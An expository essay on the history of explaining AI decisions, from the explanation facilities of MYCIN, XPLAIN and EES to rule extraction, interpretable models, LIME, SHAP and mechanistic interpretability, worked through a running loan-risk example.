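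The trace also left out any strategy behind the order of the questions. The loan system asks about income before missed payments, perhaps because whoever wrote Rule 1 thought applicants would find the income question easier, or perhaps for no reason. MYCIN's ordering was deliberate in some places and arbitrary in others. The people who wrote its rules often arranged the conditions within a rule for a purpose, such as establishing that a patient had meningitis before asking whether it was bacterial. But MYCIN tried the rules themselves in numerical order, which depended only on when people had entered them. A student who watched it ask about neurosurgery, then crowded housing, then alcoholism would not have found a diagnostic plan in that sequence.

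Some conditions only controlled which questions the program asked. One rule applied to patients who were alcoholic and over 17. The age condition kept the program from asking whether children were alcoholics, but a reader might conclude that something medically important happens at 17.

Davis, who built the WHY and HOW commands, had pointed out in 1976 that MYCIN lacked justifications for its rules and knowledge about planning. These gaps became pressing when Clancey used the explanations for a purpose they were clearly inadequate for.

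### What users wanted to know

William Swartout found similar problems in a program that advised physicians on doses of digitalis, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat but is poisonous in excess. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes informal trials in the spring of 1979, where medical students and fellows ran the program and asked questions aloud while he tried to answer them. They asked how it calculated its figures, why its advice was reasonable, and what its terms meant. The program's explanation routines, which translated its code into English, could handle questions about method but not requests for justification. When one user asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose, Swartout had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. He did not formally analyse the transcripts,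 so they show what kinds of question came up but not how often.

The translated code also contained a lot of bookkeeping. A user who asked how the program had checked a patient's thyroid function would read that it had added a condition to one list, removed it from another, and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. The program needed those steps to keep track of its work, but a physician would have had to guess that the last one meant a lower dose.

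Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, objects that a plain trace gives everyone the same answer, from novices to the system's own designers. Some researchers tried to shorten the trace to suit the reader. Davis's program TEIRESIAS could omit nearly certain rules, assuming they were common knowledge. In the loan system, that would remove Rule 2, which is true by definition, and with it the 20,000 limit that a rejected applicant might most want to know about.

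Johanna Moore, who worked with Swartout on later systems, concluded in 1994 that the way programs reason does not "form a good basis for understandable explanations". Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues quote her in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (1998) and add that paraphrasing a system's chain of reasoning does not make the reasoning easy to understand.

That objection is strong for end users but weaker for developers. A developer looking for a faulty rule needs to see exactly what the program did, including its housekeeping steps, and a simplified account might hide the fault.

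### XPLAIN: keeping the reasons with the program

Swartout thought the programmer had used the missing justifications to write the code. The code could run without them, just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. His solution was XPLAIN, in which an automatic programmer wrote the digitalis advisor and recorded how it had done so.

The developer first supplied a *domain model*, a set of facts about causes and effects. For example, low potassium, high calcium and too much digitalis each increase the heart's "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its normal pacemaker. This can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat.

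The developer also supplied *domain principles*, general methods for performing a task. One principle for anticipating a drug's toxic effects is to reduce the dose whenever the patient has a finding that can cause the same dangerous change as the drug can. This principle is not specific to digitalis, potassium or calcium.

The automatic programmer started from the goal of administering digitalis and broke it into more specific goals. When it reached the goal of anticipating toxicity, it searched the domain model for findings that fitted the principle. It found low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a step to check for each. It continued until it had reduced every goal to basic operations, and it saved the tree of goals along with the facts and principles it had used.

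If a user asked why the digitalis advisor needed the potassium level, XPLAIN's explanation routines looked up the principle behind that step and filled in the matching facts. The answer was that low potassium and excess digitalis both increase automaticity, which may lead to fibrillation, so the system lowers the dose if potassium is low. The old program would have listed its goals instead, stating that it was beginning therapy, which involved checking sensitivities, including sensitivity due to potassium. If XPLAIN had already explained potassium, it could also shorten its answer about calcium and point out the similarity. It omitted housekeeping steps from answers to physicians because the developer had marked those steps in advance.

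A loan system built this way might start from the fact that people on low incomes have little money left for unexpected bills, and from the principle that a lender should worry about applicants who have both little to spare and a history of trouble paying. The automatic programmer could derive Rule 1 from these, and the explanation facility could cite them. The facility could not justify the limit of 20,000 unless someone also supplied facts about the cost of living.

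XPLAIN's justifications went no further than its domain model. It could state that low potassium increases automaticity, but not explain why. It also required developers to express their knowledge in a form that another program could turn into code. Swartout expected people to object that this was too hard, and he had originally planned to create the records by hand.

Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, called XPLAIN's explanations excellent but thought the information in them best suited to people who build expert systems. That view is hard to reconcile with the answer about potassium, which deals with a patient's heart rather than how a program works.

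### Explainable Expert Systems: one specification for both jobs

Swartout and his colleagues developed the idea into a framework called Explainable Expert Systems (EES), sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*, Neches, Swartout and Moore (1985) argue that expert systems were hard to maintain, as well as hard to explain, because developers had not recorded their design knowledge. With EES, developers wrote a specification containing definitions, facts about the domain and general plans for solving problems. An automatic program writer derived the working system from this specification, and the explanation facility drew on both the specification and the record of the derivation. To change the system, developers would edit the specification and derive the program again.

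In *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris illustrates the framework with an advisor that suggests improvements to Lisp programs. One suggestion is to replace `setq` with `setf`. Both assign values, but `setf` can assign them to more kinds of storage location. A conventional expert system would contain a rule to make the replacement. EES's program writer instead started with the goal of making the user's program easier to maintain and looked for a plan to apply changes that would do so. It found none, but the specification defined these changes as ones that replace a construct with another of more general use. The program writer restated the goal in those terms, listed the changes that fitted, and found a plan for each, including the change from `setq` to `setf`.

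This record allowed EES to answer follow-up questions that MYCIN would have handled badly. When the user asked why they should make the replacement, EES answered that it would make the program easier to maintain. If the user then asked "Why?" again, MYCIN would have gone up to the next goal and explained why it was trying to make the program easier to maintain, even though the user had requested that. EES interpreted the question as being about its last statement and explained how the two commands differ. If the user did not understand a definition and typed "Huh?", EES offered an example.

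The explanation component of EES had to keep a record of its own explanations, including the purpose of each part. It also had a library of explanation strategies, a model of what the user knew and a history of the conversation. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, insist that explanations must come from the same knowledge that the system uses to solve problems. But they also want a facility that can rephrase, answer follow-up questions and adapt to the user, which requires considerable machinery of its own. EES therefore took more work both to build the system and to build its explanation component.

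Few developers seem to have wanted to do the extra work. Paris lists several systems built with EES, including one for diagnosing faults in local computer networks and one for assisting cardiologists in intensive care, but describes them as "demonstration-size". Barzilay and colleagues report that developers were slow to adopt such frameworks, and suggest that the abstract specification looked like a burden because it did not obviously help the system with its main job, reaching conclusions. The promise of easier maintenance apparently did not persuade developers.

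### NEOMYCIN: making the strategy explicit

XPLAIN dealt mainly with why a step was reasonable. Clancey wanted students to learn how a good diagnostician decides what to consider next, so he and his colleagues reorganised MYCIN's knowledge into a new system, NEOMYCIN.

MYCIN could already use *metarules*, which are rules about the use of other rules. For patients with a pelvic abscess, one metarule made the program try rules mentioning one group of bacteria before rules mentioning another. The first group causes pelvic infections more often, and it makes sense to consider common causes first. The metarule put the rules in the right order but did not contain this reason. A programmer would also have had to write many similar metarules to cover other infections.

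Clancey's solution was to separate the general strategy from the medical facts. NEOMYCIN's metarules refer to categories such as common and unusual causes, without naming particular diseases. A separate classification records which causes belong to each category. When the program is evaluating bacterial meningitis and reaches the metarule for pursuing unusual causes, it looks up the organisms listed as unusual causes and investigates them.

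NEOMYCIN could explain why it asked a question by describing how the question fit into its overall plan. Southwick gives the example of a user who asks why it matters whether a patient has been in hospital recently. The system replies that it is trying to "round out the diagnostic information" by looking into the patient's medical history. MYCIN would have answered the same question by printing a rule. A loan system with a design similar to NEOMYCIN's might explain that it asks for facts the applicant can easily supply before those that require a search of the records.

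To reorganise the rules, Clancey and his colleagues spent many hours with the people who had written them, working out what the various conditions were for. Some of NEOMYCIN's strategy remained implicit, because the system could not always explain the order of its metarules. None of the systems Clancey discusses, including NEOMYCIN, represented the medical justifications for its rules, so a student could learn why a question came up at a particular point but not why tetracycline is bad for children.

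Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey still believed that his distinction between strategy, structure and support "holds up". But he had come to see a drawback to making everything explicit. Physicians may follow a rough maxim, such as asking general questions before specific ones. If a programmer replaces the maxim with exact conditions for its use, the program needs more information, such as how rare a finding is and whether the physician is in a hurry. The program may also fail to apply the maxim where it would have helped.

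Clancey had also stopped regarding justifications as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. He now called them "design rationales" and noted that people can find any number of reasons for or against a rule as circumstances change. Likewise, XPLAIN's records showed which reasons had gone into the program but could not show that those reasons were good.

### REX: a separate argument for the same conclusion

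Michael Wick and William Thompson took the opposite approach to Swartout's. Their system, REX, left the expert system unchanged. According to Barzilay and colleagues, once the expert system had reached a conclusion, REX used separate knowledge of the domain to construct a chain of causes leading from the facts of the case to that conclusion.

Wick calls this "reconstructive" explanation, and distinguishes the expert system's line of reasoning from the line of explanation that the user sees. He argues that human experts do something similar. They seldom remember every step they took to solve a problem, so they combine what they remember with other knowledge, such as textbook material. Wick suggests that this freedom may be part of why human explanations are so good. Reconstructive explanation also lets developers choose a method of reasoning that is too complicated for users and explain the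 result more simply.

In the loan example, a reconstructive explainer would start with an income of 18,000, a missed payment and the conclusion that the risk is high. Its explanation might be that someone on that income has little left after rent, and so would struggle to catch up after falling behind. An applicant would probably find that more helpful than the two rules. But the same explanation applies almost equally well to someone who earns 21,000, whose income the system would not rate as low. Because the explanation omits the income limit, an applicant who relied on it would not know that a small raise could change the outcome.

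Moore and Paris require explanations to come from the system's own knowledge, which would rule out this approach. Barzilay and colleagues object, more practically, that someone has to write a second body of knowledge about the domain and that the explainer has to repeat much of the expert system's reasoning.

The Security Assistant, an expert system that recommends ways to protect computer systems, illustrates an approach intended to avoid the drawbacks of both EES and REX. As it reasons, it fills in a simplified model of the domain, separate from its rules, and its explanations use that model. In the rules, the link between a defence and the damage it prevents is part of a relation among five things, including where the defence is and where it works. The simplified model links only the defence and the damage, which is closer to how people think about them. Because the model is separate,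 one person could write the rules without considering explanation while another designed the explanations.

By 1998, a team that knew about EES had chosen to treat the expert system largely as a finished product and add explanations to it. Opinion had already been moving that way. Wick reports that researchers at workshops in 1988 and 1990 argued heatedly over whether explanation was a major task in its own right, and that most participants at a similar workshop in 1993 agreed that it was. He was a leading advocate of the idea and may not have been entirely neutral, but the Security Assistant suggests that others also wanted to separate explanation from reasoning.

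### How close these designs are to modern ones

XPLAIN and EES resemble today's interpretable models in one important respect: their designers considered explanation before building them and let it affect the design. Swartout and Clancey wanted to supply reasons that the rules and procedures in earlier systems did not contain, and Swartout's group also wanted systems that were easier to maintain. Opaque learned models cannot have prompted this approach, because the systems they criticised consisted of rules and procedures written by people, which the explanation facilities could already print in English.

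The finished products are less alike. People can understand a short rule list by reading it, whereas XPLAIN's explanations depended on a record of how the automatic programmer had derived the code. MYCIN's readable rules make it closer to an interpretable model than XPLAIN is. A learned rule list also has the weakness Clancey found in MYCIN. A judge could follow every step of Rudin's three rules for predicting re-arrest and still not know why they should hold, which is the kind of explanation XPLAIN added.

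REX resembles post-hoc explanation in that both start from a finished system and may reach its conclusions by a different route from the one it took. But Wick and Thompson could have used a readable trace and departed from it because they thought they could give users something better, whereas developers who explain a neural network usually have no readable trace.

The explanations also differ in content. A surrogate model that imitated the loan system well would have to reproduce the limit of 20,000, or something close to it, but could not give a reason for the limit. REX could give reasons because it drew on knowledge that people had written down about the domain, but it did not have to match the system's behaviour in other cases. Its explanations are therefore closer to the independent explanations that Nunes and Jannach recommend than to those of LIME or SHAP.

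## How learned models changed the task of explanation

MYCIN's explanation facility could turn a record of the program's reasoning into English because the program's rules used terms that physicians knew. A neural network can produce an equally complete record, but it consists of numbers with no assigned meaning. Some researchers responded by building models that people can read, while others kept the opaque models and built separate tools to explain them.

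### A trace made of numbers

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. The input units hold the facts of a case, the output units give the answer, and the hidden units in between combine what they receive. Each hidden or output unit *i* multiplies the activation *a* of every unit *j* that feeds it by a weight *w*, sums the results and adds a constant *θ*:

$$net_i = \sum_j w_{ij}a_j + \theta_i$$

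The unit then usually maps this total to a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, and passes the result on. Training sets the weights and constants.

Suppose the lender from the previous section replaces its two rules with a network trained on past loans. The network estimates the risk of default at 0.10 for applicants with neither a low income nor a missed payment, 0.20 for those with only a low income, 0.30 for those with only a missed payment, and 0.80 for those with both. A rejected applicant with both asks HOW. The lender could answer with a full trace, which might begin with the fourth hidden unit's activation of 0.62, which the network multiplied by 1.9. Every line of the trace would be correct, but no one decided what the fourth hidden unit stands for, so a translation routine would have no English phrase to print for it.

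*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives three reasons why such networks are hard to understand. First, they have hundreds or thousands of parameters (today's large language models have billions). Second, the effect of one input can depend on the others. For example, a missed payment might add 0.20 to one applicant's risk and 0.60 to another's. Third, networks often learn "distributed representations", in which each meaningful idea corresponds to a pattern across many hidden units and each unit contributes to several ideas. Naming the units one at a time may therefore fail to explain the network.

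In 1950, Alan Turing expected that a learning machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" (quoted in Bau, 2024, *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*).

### Bayesian networks: named parts, surprising conclusions

Bayesian networks were easier to explain because people can name all their parts. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. The lender's four risks would make one such table, with arrows running from low income and missed payment to default. The probabilities can come from experts, data or both, so these models fall between expert systems and learned models.

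Lacave and Díez, in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (2002), trace the appeal of these networks to the failings of older ways of handling uncertainty. MYCIN's certainty factors, such as the 0.8 in its *Neisseria* rule, turned out to be inconsistent and could lead to wrong results. Bayesian networks avoid this inconsistency because they follow the laws of probability. But people do not naturally reason that way, so Lacave and Díez conclude that these networks need explanation even more than systems that imitate human experts.

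In *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (1990), Henrion and Druzdzel looked for explanations closer to how people reason. They asked people to think aloud about Harry, who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house. Harry may have a cold or an allergy to a cat. He then notices small paw prints, and later hears a small dog barking next door. With the probabilities that Henrion and Druzdzel assign, the chance of a cold is about 0.52 after the sneeze, 0.27 after the paw prints and 0.45 after the bark. Barking has no direct connection with colds, but a dog would account for the paw prints, which makes a cat less likely and a cold more likely as the cause of the sneezing.

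Most people could easily tell the direction of these changes, though they rarely used numbers. Some followed the evidence from one event to the next. More often, they compared complete stories, such as one in which Harry has a cold and the dog left the prints. Henrion and Druzdzel designed a method of explanation based on each approach. Comparing stories is more natural, but it can badly mislead a reader if the explanation leaves out a likely story.

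Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues point out in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* (2025) that people have trouble with these networks despite their reputation for transparency, and that even experts cannot foresee how evidence will spread along a long path. In their online experiment with 124 people, those who received text, coloured diagrams or both answered questions about the effects of evidence better than those who saw only a standard display. Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (2025), found that written explanations improved understanding and trust, also among 124 people. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) presents a way to convert networks that assign each case to one of several classes into logical circuits, which programs can analyse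 more easily.

All of this work adds an explanation component to a model that people could already inspect. People can understand a model's parts without being able to follow how they combine.

### Extracting rules from a trained network

A more direct way to restore MYCIN's advantages is to extract rules from a network after training. This can work perfectly for very small networks. Craven's thesis gives an example with five true-or-false inputs, weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a constant of −9. The network answers "yes" if the total is above zero, and three rules describe it exactly. Under one rule, the answer is "yes" if the first two inputs are true and the fifth is false. The total is then at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, because the other two inputs cannot lower it.

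Searching for such rules quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. With *n* yes-or-no inputs, there are 3ⁿ possible rules that join conditions with "and", because a rule can require each input to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it. Fifteen inputs allow more than 14 million rules. Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano, who developed one of the first methods in 1988, limited the number of conditions in a rule, but Craven shows that this shortcut could accept rules that did not match the network's behavior.

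Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoided the search in the mid-1990s by treating the network as a teacher. Their algorithm, TREPAN, learns a decision tree that imitates the network:

1. It asks the network to classify all the training examples and uses those answers in place of the real outcomes.
2. It starts with a tree that has a single leaf, and repeatedly picks the leaf where a further question could most improve the imitation. The score for a leaf is the share of cases that reach it multiplied by the share of those cases that the tree gets wrong, where "wrong" means different from the network.
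3. It collects at least 1,000 cases that would reach that leaf. If the training data contain too few, it invents more and asks the network to classify them.
4. It finds the yes-or-no question that best separates the classes, then tries to improve it by requiring at least *m* of *n* conditions to hold.
5. It stops dividing a leaf when nearly all the cases there belong to one class, and stops altogether when the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 questions in the experiments.

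Ordinary tree learning has few examples left by the time it reaches the lower branches. TREPAN solves this problem by inventing more cases. But it draws the value of each input separately, within the limits set by the tree's earlier questions, so it might invent a 19-year-old applicant with thirty years of employment. The network will classify this applicant too, and the tree may then include a branch for applicants who could not exist.

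Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data. Fidelity here is the percentage of test cases on which the tree and the network agree.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
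| Congressional votes | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They also contained fewer questions. For protein-coding DNA, they averaged 10 questions compared with 155 for C4.5's trees, although some of TREPAN's questions contained several conditions. Craven and Shavlik measured comprehensibility by tree size and did not test whether people understood the trees.

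The tree's prediction differed from the network's for roughly one patient in 17 in the heart disease data and one sequence in seven in the promoter data. In those cases, the tree explains a prediction that the network did not make.

Suppose the lender counts a risk above 0.5 as high. TREPAN would probably find that the network classifies an applicant as high risk when they have both a low income and a missed payment, which is Rule 1 of the old expert system. The lender would recover its rule but lose the distinction between a risk of 0.10 and one of 0.30.

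The lender could also discard the network and use the tree to make decisions. TREPAN's output would then be a readable model in its own right rather than an explanation of the network. On Craven and Shavlik's tasks, the trees were between 1.4 and 3.0 percentage points less accurate than the networks.

Later researchers extended the method. According to *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022), TREPAN was the first algorithm to approximate a neural network with a decision tree, and several successors replaced its *m*-of-*n* questions, which are awkward when there are many inputs. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) presents TREPAC, which learns trees from classifiers built on the language model BERT, and uses these trees to study gender bias. TREPAC's "probably approximately correct" guarantee covers only agreement between outputs. Given enough queries, there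 is a high probability that the tree will seldom disagree with the classifier on similar cases.

### Models built to be readable

A developer can choose a type of model that people can read, then fit it to the data, instead of explaining an opaque model. This idea is about as old as XPLAIN. Bau dates two of its main branches, the decision-tree algorithm CART and generalized additive models, to 1984 and 1986 respectively. Readable learned models therefore developed alongside explanation facilities, and statisticians were among those leading the work.

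An additive model gives each input its own function and adds up the results:

$$y = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_3(x_3) + \cdots$$

A reader can plot each function as a curve and see, for example, how predicted income changes with age. The lender's four risks can't be split up in this way, although Bau states that any function of several inputs can be. A low income alone adds 0.10 to the base risk of 0.10, and a missed payment alone adds 0.20, so an additive model that fitted the first three risks would predict 0.40 for applicants with both. The network predicts 0.80. Additive models of risk usually work with log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), but even on that scale the prediction is only 0.49. The theorem Bau cites, by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, allows further functions to act on the sums, which makes the result much harder to read.

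Developers can fix the model by adding terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can view as small tables or heat maps. Rich Caruana, Yin Lou and colleagues did this in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* also describes a well-known cautionary example. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-learning program trained on the same data produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

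Pneumonia patients with asthma really had died less often, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to send such patients home could have killed some. The researchers decided against using the neural network. It had probably learned the same pattern, and they could have corrected for asthma, but they had no way to know what other misleading patterns it had learned.

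The 2015 additive model represents the effect of asthma as a single term, which physicians can spot and developers can change. It was about as accurate as the opaque models Caruana and colleagues compared it with. But it still did not show why patients with asthma had done well. People had to know how hospitals treat these patients to understand that, just as they had to know about children's teeth to understand MYCIN's tetracycline rule.

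A short rule list is even simpler. The lender could write its whole model as one: if income is low and there is a missed payment, the risk is 0.80; otherwise, if there is a missed payment, it is 0.30; otherwise, if income is low, it is 0.20; otherwise, it is 0.10. An applicant could read this and work out how each change would affect the risk.

Researchers are still working on readable models. Bau describes a 2019 algorithm that searches for the best possible small tree, whereas CART picks the best question at each step. Bau also describes later software that lets people choose among many trees that are nearly as good. Other researchers have replaced the curves in additive models with small neural networks. According to Bau, trees and additive models are still used in practice where there are fairly few inputs and each one means something to people.

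Scientists also use programs that search for a short equation to fit experimental data. In *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, Rowan and Doostan (2025) complain that researchers in this area tend to treat a short equation as automatically interpretable. They argue that a scientist needs to understand the mechanism behind the equation, and that brevity sometimes doesn't help. Clancey made a similar complaint about MYCIN's rules.

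### Explaining one prediction at a time

Bau describes 2012 as an earthquake for the field. That year AlexNet, a deep neural network, far outperformed its rivals at recognising objects in images, and many developers concluded that models were worth having even if nobody had designed them to be readable. Users still wanted to know the reasons for the models' predictions. The methods that became most popular explain single predictions without changing the model.

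Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). Like TREPAN, LIME fits a simple model to a complex model's outputs, but it explains one prediction at a time. It makes many altered copies of a case, for instance by deleting words from an email, and runs the complex model on each. It then fits a linear model to the resulting scores, counting copies that resemble the original more heavily, and reports the inputs with the largest weights in the linear model. In one demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which only the wolves had snow behind them, and LIME's explanations highlighted the snow.

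The answer depends on what counts as similar. The applicant with a low income and a missed payment has only four possible copies. If LIME weights all four equally, the fitted line attributes 0.30 to income and 0.40 to the missed payment. If it gives almost no weight to the copy with neither problem, which resembles the applicant least, the attributions approach 0.50 and 0.60. This second fitted line is accurate about changing one factor at a time, but it would predict an impossible risk of −0.30 for someone with neither problem.

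SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), replaces this choice with a rule from game theory. Lloyd Shapley had asked in 1953 how to divide a team's winnings fairly among players who contribute different amounts in different combinations. His answer was to imagine the players joining one by one, record how much each adds on arrival, and average over every possible order. For a model, the inputs are the players and the prediction is the winnings. If *N* is the set of all *n* inputs and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when the model knows only the inputs in *S*, the value for input *i* is:

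$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)]$$

The lender uses two inputs, which can be added in two orders. The starting point is an applicant with neither problem, whose risk is 0.10. If low income is added first, it raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.20, a contribution of 0.10. If it is added second, it raises the risk from 0.30 to 0.80, a contribution of 0.50. Its value is the average, 0.30. A missed payment contributes 0.20 if added first and 0.60 if added second, so its value is 0.40. The two values add up to the total rise of 0.70.

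But neither value shows that the two problems are far worse in combination. Separately they add 0.10 and 0.20, and the remaining 0.40 appears only when both are present. The Shapley calculation gives half of this interaction to each input. A different model with no interaction at all would receive exactly the same explanation:

| | Lender's network | Model with no interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with neither problem | 0.10 | 0.10 |
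| Risk with low income only | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Risk with missed payment only | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Risk with both | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Shapley value of low income | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Shapley value of missed payment | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If the lender rejects anyone whose risk is above 0.35, the applicant could qualify under the network by fixing either problem, but fixing only one would not be enough under the other model. The applicant needs the table or the rule list to find this out. Developers can calculate Shapley values for pairs of inputs to reveal the interaction, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of inputs, and the usual charts don't show these values.

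In practice, SHAP often has to estimate Shapley values, because even thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets. Most models also can't run with an input missing, so SHAP usually fills the gap with values from other cases. The explanation therefore depends on which cases the developer chooses for comparison.

Saliency maps do a similar job for images. In the version that Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman proposed in 2013, a program calculates how much a slight change to each pixel would change the score for a class, such as "dog", and displays the most influential pixels as bright spots. The map can show that the dog's head influenced the score, but not which feature of the head mattered, for example the shape of the ears or the texture of the fur.

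Most practitioners in a small survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues reported using feature-attribution methods like these. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) finds that most methods in the field explain a model's outputs, that many do so after training, and that the explanations often mean little to people without technical training. An engineer may think a ranked list of influential inputs is enough, while the manager who receives it wants to know what would happen if the company changed one of them. As the loan example shows, the list may not contain the answer. Experiments have also found serious mismatches between post-hoc explanations and what the model did.

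### Looking inside the network

LIME and SHAP can explain a model's outputs without examining its internal workings, whereas researchers in mechanistic interpretability study those workings directly. They search for *features*, patterns of activity that correspond to something a person can recognise, and *circuits*, the connections through which some features produce others. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues describe how a circuit in an image classifier detects cars by combining earlier detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels.

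Suppose the lender's network has a hidden unit that becomes active only when an applicant has both problems, and the rest of the network adds their separate effects on the log-odds scale. A researcher might find the unit by comparing its activity across many applicants, then test its role by switching it off. If the predicted risk for an applicant with both problems fell from 0.80 to 0.49 and nobody else's changed, the researcher would have good evidence that the unit computes the interaction. SHAP's two numbers do not provide this information about how the network works.

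Real networks are rarely so tidy, because they use the distributed representations that Craven described. The main response has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Many of these items have a recognisable meaning, but the rewriting is approximate, and someone still has to decide what to call each item.

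*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 report from the AI company Anthropic, used a related technique to trace how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers individual prompts. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to Sacramento. The researchers judged that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. Even for those prompts, it captured only part of what happened inside the model.

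By 2026, explaining learned models was a major research area, but people were using models far more powerful than any that could be fully explained. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) repeats a comparison made by Anthropic's interpretability team, which likened the situation to engineers flying 747s while understanding aviation at the level of the Wright brothers.

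### Does accuracy require an opaque model?

Rudin argues that deep networks and other complicated classifiers often do no better than rule lists or simple weighted sums on well-prepared tables of data whose columns already mean something, such as age, income or number of past offences. The main example is the three-rule list for predicting re-arrest, which is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts that may draw on more than 130 pieces of information. If readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones, developers have less reason to accept opaque models and explain them afterwards.

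This example is less conclusive than it sounds. Both models are right only about two thirds of the time, and if nobody can predict re-arrest well, a short list will tie with a complicated model even if complicated models are generally more accurate. Rudin's broader argument is that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and that a large group of good models probably includes a readable one. This is plausible but has to be checked for each problem, and finding the readable model can take much more work than training an opaque one.

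Craven and Shavlik's results lend some unexpected support to Rudin's view that accuracy need not require opacity. On heart disease, the network beat C4.5's tree by 13.5 percentage points, but TREPAN found a tree that recovered 10.8 of those points with fewer questions. Most of the gap therefore came from how C4.5 searched for a tree, and very little from the limits of trees themselves. However, the data set had only 303 patients. On the other three tasks, TREPAN recovered between about 30 and 53 per cent of the gap, so the network kept some advantage on all four.

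Readable models work much less well for language. Bau notes that even in the 1990s, researchers who tried decision trees for language modelling reported worse results than they got from simple statistics on word sequences. No one has produced a readable model that can translate, write programs and hold a conversation as well as a large language model.

Cheng argues that no one could fully explain a language model with a set of human-readable rules. Rules that covered every input would amount to an expert system, and decades of experience have shown expert systems to be weaker than language models, so the rules cannot capture everything the model can do. Cheng concludes that the valuable capabilities are exactly the ones that rules leave out, and compares them to the skill of a master butcher who can't put into words how he angles the knife.

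The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. The expert systems that fell short were rule bases that people wrote by interviewing experts. A complete description of a language model would be a vastly larger rule base, which nobody has ever built. The failure of the first kind does not show that the second is impossible. Craven points out that a finite set of if-then rules can exactly describe any network whose inputs and outputs take only a limited number of values. This includes language models, since they read a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary. The difficulty is the length of the list, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten tokens.

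Cheng attributes the difficulty to a mismatch between discrete rules and continuous processes, not to length. But a language model runs on digital hardware, which also works in discrete steps, so size seems the better explanation. It also leaves more room for progress, because a good theory can compress many cases. Explanations don't have to consist of if-then rules either, since people can read the curves of an additive model.

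The conclusion is also stronger than the argument can support. Some capabilities may be beyond any readable set of rules, but a model's unexplained behaviour also includes its mistakes, so not all of it is valuable. Cheng accepts that partial explanations are useful for science and safety, and objects only to the hope of a complete one. With that qualification, the practical point is sound. Anyone who wants what language models currently do best has to accept a model that nobody can read in full. That reason for accepting an unreadable model does not apply to a lender who chooses among applicants using a few dozen columns of data.

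### Which responses changed the model

Additive models, short rule lists and small trees serve as their own explanations. Rules extracted from a network do too, if the developer discards the network and keeps the rules. With every other method, the developer finishes the model first and then adds a separate explanation, such as a commentary on a Bayesian network, a LIME or SHAP chart, or a saliency map. Mechanistic interpretability also relies on separate tools, and a rejected applicant is unlikely to see its results.

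In *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020) similarly write that the early focus on system traces "has expanded" to include the interpretability of learned models. They regard this newer work as a first generation that does not yet give users what they need. They recommend that developers design explanation facilities early, together with the rest of the system, much as Swartout did.

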